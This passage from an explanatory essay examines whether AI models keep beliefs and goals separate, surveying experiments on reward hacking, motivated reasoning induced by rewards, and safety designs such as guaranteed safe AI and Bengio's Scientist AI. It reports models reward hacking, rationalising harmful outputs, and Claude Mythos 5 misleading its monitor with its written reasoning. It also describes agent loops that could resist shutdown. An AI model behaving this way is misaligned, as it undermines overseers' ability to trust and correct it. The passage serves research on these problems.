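Neither study found a separate part of the model that the researchers could adjust. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. In the later study, pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing it in a random direction.

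Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning worked much better. When the researchers added one saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its confidence in its eventual move had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. The sentence contained no new information about the grid, which was in the model's input throughout, and did not change the model's task.

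### Text about AI that changes conduct

If beliefs and goals were separate in language models, teaching a model a fact about AI systems should not change its goals. A person can learn that accountants often steal and still not want to steal. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested this with documents about Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The documents discussed whether Claude tends to do this but contained no examples of it. Training on them could make reward hacking more or less common. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

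In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it noticeably. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

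These results don't fit the view that learning new facts leaves a model's goals unchanged. For a model that learned to act by predicting text, expecting an AI assistant to do something may be the same as tending to do it, much like the self-fulfilling predictions of active inference. A defender of the separation between beliefs and goals can reply that the model still has the same goal, to behave as an assistant would, and has only learned something new about assistants. A simpler explanation is that training on more text of one kind makes the model more likely to produce similar text, without changing anything properly called a belief or goal. All three explanations predict the same change in behavior, so the experiments don't establish which mechanism produced it.

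They do matter for anyone who wants to edit a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also used machine-written documents to teach a model about cakes, and there is no obvious reason why that would make it more or less honest. Facts about AI systems seem to be different because the model is itself an AI system.

What a model has learned about a type of behaviour may also affect which goals it acquires from a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), models that learned to reward hack during training then misbehaved in other ways. Adding a single line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this other misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that the models had already learned from text that hacking and misalignment go together, and that the extra line broke this association.

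If that is right, the same reward for the same behaviour can produce different goals, depending on what the model takes the behaviour to mean. Another possible explanation for the line's effect is that the model learned to hack only when told that hacking is allowed, a habit that would not carry over to prompts without that permission.

### Reasons that follow the reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the reverse influence, that of training rewards on a model's reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one, and for always recommending one type of option in each of the other four: the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers used the best and the worst to adjust it.

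They then gave the trained models a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked them to reason before answering. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning contained more excuses. In one case, the reasoning justified writing a racist essay by claiming that it would make people angry and so lead to social change. In another, the model was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but its reasoning favoured an immediate payoff, partly because it might not need the delayed one in a year.

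The effect appeared whichever answer the researchers had rewarded. The model trained to prefer safe options found reasons for caution when following the principles meant taking a risk, and the model trained to prefer risky options did the reverse. The models were therefore probably not just getting better at judging which option was wise.

Howe and Carroll measured the bias by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In a sample of 50 responses from one setting, 46 of its ratings were within one point of a human author's. They ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs. In the four settings about payoffs and risk, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend a choice it had already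 made. Telling the models to follow the principles directly made them comply more often, but in most settings the bias still grew with training.

The experiment shows that rewarding a choice can change what a model says about the relevant facts. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when it explained away evidence that its targets were real. It's less clear that the reward changed what the models *believe*. Training adjusted whole responses, including the reasoning, so the models may have learned to write reasoning that fits the rewarded answer.

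Howe and Carroll did not test whether the training also changed what the model believes. One way to test this would be to ask the trained model the same factual question when no choice depends on the answer. If it still judged correctly how useful a delayed payment would be, the reward would have changed only how it argues. If its judgment had shifted there too, training meant to change a preference would also have changed a belief.

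## Designs that separate a world model from an objective

Engineers who can't tell whether a trained network keeps its beliefs and goals apart can instead build a system from separate parts. One part predicts what will happen, another specifies what to aim for, and ordinary program code connects them. The designers must then achieve the separation themselves, and their safety claims depend on it.

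An AI system might supply good plans for any goal a user types in, without having goals of its own. A person making tea wants the tea, knows where the kettle is, works out what to do, and does it. But people also divide these functions between them. A management consultant makes plans for a client whose goals she needn't share, and an executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died. Software can take on part of the work too, as when a route planner finds the way to an address the user has chosen.

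People can plan for goals they don't have. A householder can work out how a burglar would get in, and then buy better locks. But it may be hard to train a general planner that doesn't pick up goals of its own and bias its plans towards them, as a consultant who wants more work might recommend more consulting. An agent's world model, planner and goal also work better when they suit one another, because the goal determines which facts are worth gathering, and a capable agent plans how to find out more. So these parts can be separate, but they may not work well in every combination.

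### From lists of beliefs to learned models

The oldest designs of this kind are belief-desire-intention programs, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. Such a program has a list of facts it currently accepts, a list of goals, and a library of plans written by programmers. Each plan states which goal it serves and when it applies. When a goal comes up, the program finds a plan for it that applies given its current beliefs, then commits to that plan. This commitment is the "intention", and it means the program doesn't have to recompute its choice at every step. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky tested an early version on fault handling for the space shuttle's thrusters, and engineers later used the approach for tasks such as managing air traffic.

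An engineer can delete a goal from one of these programs and see that every fact is still there. But much of the program's knowledge is in its plans, which are organized by goal. If someone adds a new goal without writing a plan for it, the program does nothing, even if its facts would be enough to work out how to achieve the goal.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which a learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost module learns to anticipate future costs, but the designers fix the rest in advance. The safety claim depends on the fixed part. If that part includes a large penalty for hurting people, and training can't alter the penalty, the system should avoid any action that it predicts will hurt someone.

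Meta had built part of such a design by 2025. Its V-JEPA 2 model learned to predict video from more than a million hours of footage, and then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from 62 hours of recordings. An operator gives the robot a picture of the result she wants, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to that picture. She can change the goal by changing the picture, so the goal is separate from the world model, but this only works for goals that a picture can show. A penalty for hurting people is much harder to supply, because designers would need a way to detect harm from the numbers that the model uses to represent a scene.

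Language agents store their beliefs and goals as written text. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had a diary, and the program looked up relevant entries and prompted the model for the character's next action. One character started with a written intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She told others, the news went into their diaries, and five of them came. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are safer than systems trained by reward, because people can state the agents' goals in ordinary language and read their plans. Of the learned designs, only this one was in wide use by late 2026, though most of these agents' knowledge is in the network, not in their notes.

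### Proofs about a system that nobody understands

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the division outside the AI. (David Dalrymple is the researcher known as Davidad, whose idea Ngo used in his model of belief webs.) Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
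- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can be completely opaque. If the proof holds, it makes no difference whether the AI has separate beliefs and goals, or what they are. The safety claim depends on whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification covers the harms people care about.

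By 2024 engineers had written suitable world models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and specifications for limited properties such as avoiding collisions. Doing this for a chatbot is much harder. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a detailed model of what happens when people follow it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. But the verifier would then have to find the chatbot's beliefs, the problem the approach otherwise avoids. None of the leading general-purpose systems of late 2026 came with a guarantee of this kind.

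### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that has beliefs but no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and give more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Bengio and his colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the large neural network needed to play well. Scientist AI would learn the equivalent of the rules from data, then train the inference machine on examples simulated from them.

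Both parts belong to the belief side of the split. Any goal would be in the surrounding program code, where people could inspect it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities.

A system that learns from human writing could easily pick up human goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes relabelling the training text. If somebody has written "AI systems must resist being switched off", the system learns that this person wrote the sentence and uses that as evidence about them, instead of imitating the sentence. It treats whether the sentence is true as a separate question.

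They also require that training never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence-invariance. This rules out rewarding the predictor for answers that users like. It even rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, because a predictor can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

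Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced the safety case as a new mathematical framework. The framework specifies what the relabelling of text has to achieve but includes no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero still describes Scientist AI as something it is building towards. The short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing language model to judge the risks of other systems' actions. That would be quicker, but it wouldn't remove whatever the model had already picked up from imitating people.

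### What the world model leaves out

No world model contains everything. In guaranteed safe AI, the specification determines how much detail the model needs. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot must never bump into anyone. Its world model has to track where people are, but it can ignore which of them are infectious. If the hospital then adds that the robot must never carry an infection between wards, the new requirement can't be stated in terms of the old model, so someone has to extend the model before the verifier can prove anything about infections. MuZero's model, which learned only what mattered for one reward, has a similar limitation. LeCun's design makes this dependence explicit by including a module that adjusts perception and the world model to suit the current task.

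Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions of any kind, but limited computing power also forces it to favor some theories over others. Bengio and colleagues expect it to prefer theories that take less computation to use, such as chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. They also expect it to neglect theories that don't help in the areas its designers chose to train it on. In the 2026 safety case, the designers must name a harm in advance and give questions about it a minimum share of the training.

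The designers can reply that these choices affect only how precise the answers are. Given the data and the prior, each question has one correct probability, whatever the designers hope will happen. This is a good answer to the suspicion that choosing topics amounts to giving the system a goal, but it is less reassuring for someone who later uses the system for a new purpose and relies on predictions that its training neglected.

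A broader objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to support a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but people may not be able to check a model that a machine can use. They accept that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model has to cover human behaviour. They propose listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. The hospital robot might then hardly move, because it would have to assume that anyone could step in front of it at any moment.

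The model can also include its own uncertainty, but this weakens the guarantee over time. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most 0.001 at each step, a proof that the robot is safe holds in the real world with a probability of at least $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$ over 100 steps and at least 0.37 over 1,000.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

A predictor without goals can still be the main component of an agent. A short program could ask it what someone who wanted to take over a company would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this, deliberately or by accident.

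In this loop the goal is a line of text in the program and the beliefs are in the predictor, so the two are about as separate as they could be. The whole system is still as dangerous as any other equally capable agent with that goal. It may also take harmful steps that nobody asked for, such as resisting shutdown so that it can finish its task, even if the predictor itself has no goal of finishing the task.

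The designers reply mainly that the predictor can also serve as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, it uses the predictor to estimate how much this would raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and withholds the answer or action if the increase is too large. They would also give the predictor no memory between questions. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, they could ask it about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect. They rely partly on security and law to deal with deliberate misuse.

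A guardrail that judges one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose it blocks anything that raises the odds of a disaster by 10% or more, and the program takes 50 steps that each raise the odds by 9%. If the increases compound, they multiply the odds by $1.09^{50} \approx 74$, so a starting probability of 0.1% would rise to about 7%. The 2026 safety case sets a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. But Bengio and colleagues assume that an accurate predictor with a guardrail would stay within this limit, and they leave agents built around the predictor for later work.

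Companies may also prefer agents because a system that only answers questions can't run experiments or look things up. Bengio and colleagues answer that the code around the predictor can search databases and run simulations, as long as each step is meant to improve a prediction. The predictor itself then takes no actions, but the code that chooses the steps needs its own safety argument.

### Written goals and hidden ones

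A language agent's goal may be written in a file, but the network determines how the agent acts on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to continue text responds to a written goal with what a person who had that goal would probably write, and such a person would have other goals too. If the written goal is to win a negotiation, the model may bluff as a tough negotiator would, although nobody wrote that in the file. Later training can add more goals, or lead the model to learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it trained on.

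The experiments described earlier are reasons to take this seriously. A model whose written task was to reach a square in a maze sometimes went to collect a useless key, and Claude Mythos 5 became less likely to follow a written reminder as it took more turns. People can still read a language agent's plans and stop it, which is a useful safeguard if the written plan explains what the agent does. However, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the program monitoring it.

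For Scientist AI, the corresponding worry is that training might accidentally produce a predictor that distorts its answers to serve a hidden goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that the prior would count against this. Each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. But a network could have a goal that appears in none of the theories it considers.

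The 2026 argument covers the network itself. To cause a serious disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If this took 20 independent errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the chance of getting all of them would be 1 in $10^{20}$. Since nothing in the training rewards such a pattern, it should remain rare. Bengio and colleagues express this as a bound:

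$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply such a share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

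The bound is simple, but showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for both but don't measure either in a real network. Errors may also not be independent, since a single gap in the data can cause many mistakes in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely worsened performance on the training objective. They also accept that the network could have beliefs it can't put into words, so asking it to explain its answers would not necessarily reveal them.

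### What a designer would have to show

A claim that beliefs and goals are separate makes predictions about what happens when someone changes one of them.

| What the tester does | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the objective | predictions of what each action would lead to | the choice of action |
| Adds evidence about the world | the ranking of fully described outcomes | the predictions |
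| Removes the objective | predictions of what each action would lead to | any tendency to bring about one outcome over another |

To run the first test on a language agent, researchers could tell one copy to break into a computer and another to protect it. They would then show both the same records and ask each for the probability that the computer belongs to a real company. If one copy's estimate is 5% and the other's is 60%, while estimates from copies with the same goal differ by only a few points, the goal is affecting the belief.

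The records have to be the same because agents with different goals would look for different evidence. The questions should be about what would happen if the agent took a certain action, since its predictions of its own behaviour ought to change with its goal. They should also cover facts that matter only for the new goal, which a model like MuZero's could get wrong. The researchers also need to ask while the agent is working, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence correctly when the copy carrying out the attack did not.

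The last row of the table is a check for goals outside the part that is supposed to contain them. If an engineer removes the objective and the system still pursues a goal, the separation has failed.

A pure predictor has no objective to replace, so it needs a different test. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor gives a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will move up, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor can therefore steer the counter and still be accurate. But nothing else in the set-up favours up over down. If we swap up with down and positive numbers with negative ones, an impartial predictor's forecasts should swap in the same way. So the probabilities it gives for "up" at −3 and at 3 must add up to 1, and the one it gives at 0 must be 1/2.

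| Position of the counter | Forecast of "up" if steering towards 5 | Forecast of "up" if steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A predictor that steers towards 5 fails the test, but one that steers towards 0 passes, because the relabelling leaves 0 in the same place. If the counter instead runs in a circle from a random starting point, other relabellings are possible, and a predictor fails the test whatever number it steers towards. The test can therefore detect a preference only between outcomes that are otherwise alike, and most outcomes that people care about differ in other ways.

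An imperfect predictor may also fail because of ordinary mistakes, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process, not the finished predictor, to treat relabelled outcomes alike. They admit that this is hard to confirm from behaviour, and a designer would therefore have to show it from how the training works. One of their suggestions is to let the system's explanations of past data influence its forecasts, while preventing errors in those forecasts from changing the explanations.

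They also suggest a way to look for evidence that $C$ is large. Researchers could take predictors that do equally well on the training objective, mark the ones that give dangerous answers to a set of test questions, and check whether anything that guides the training, such as the size and direction of its corrections, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, the training could be favouring dangerous predictors even though nobody rewarded them for causing harm.
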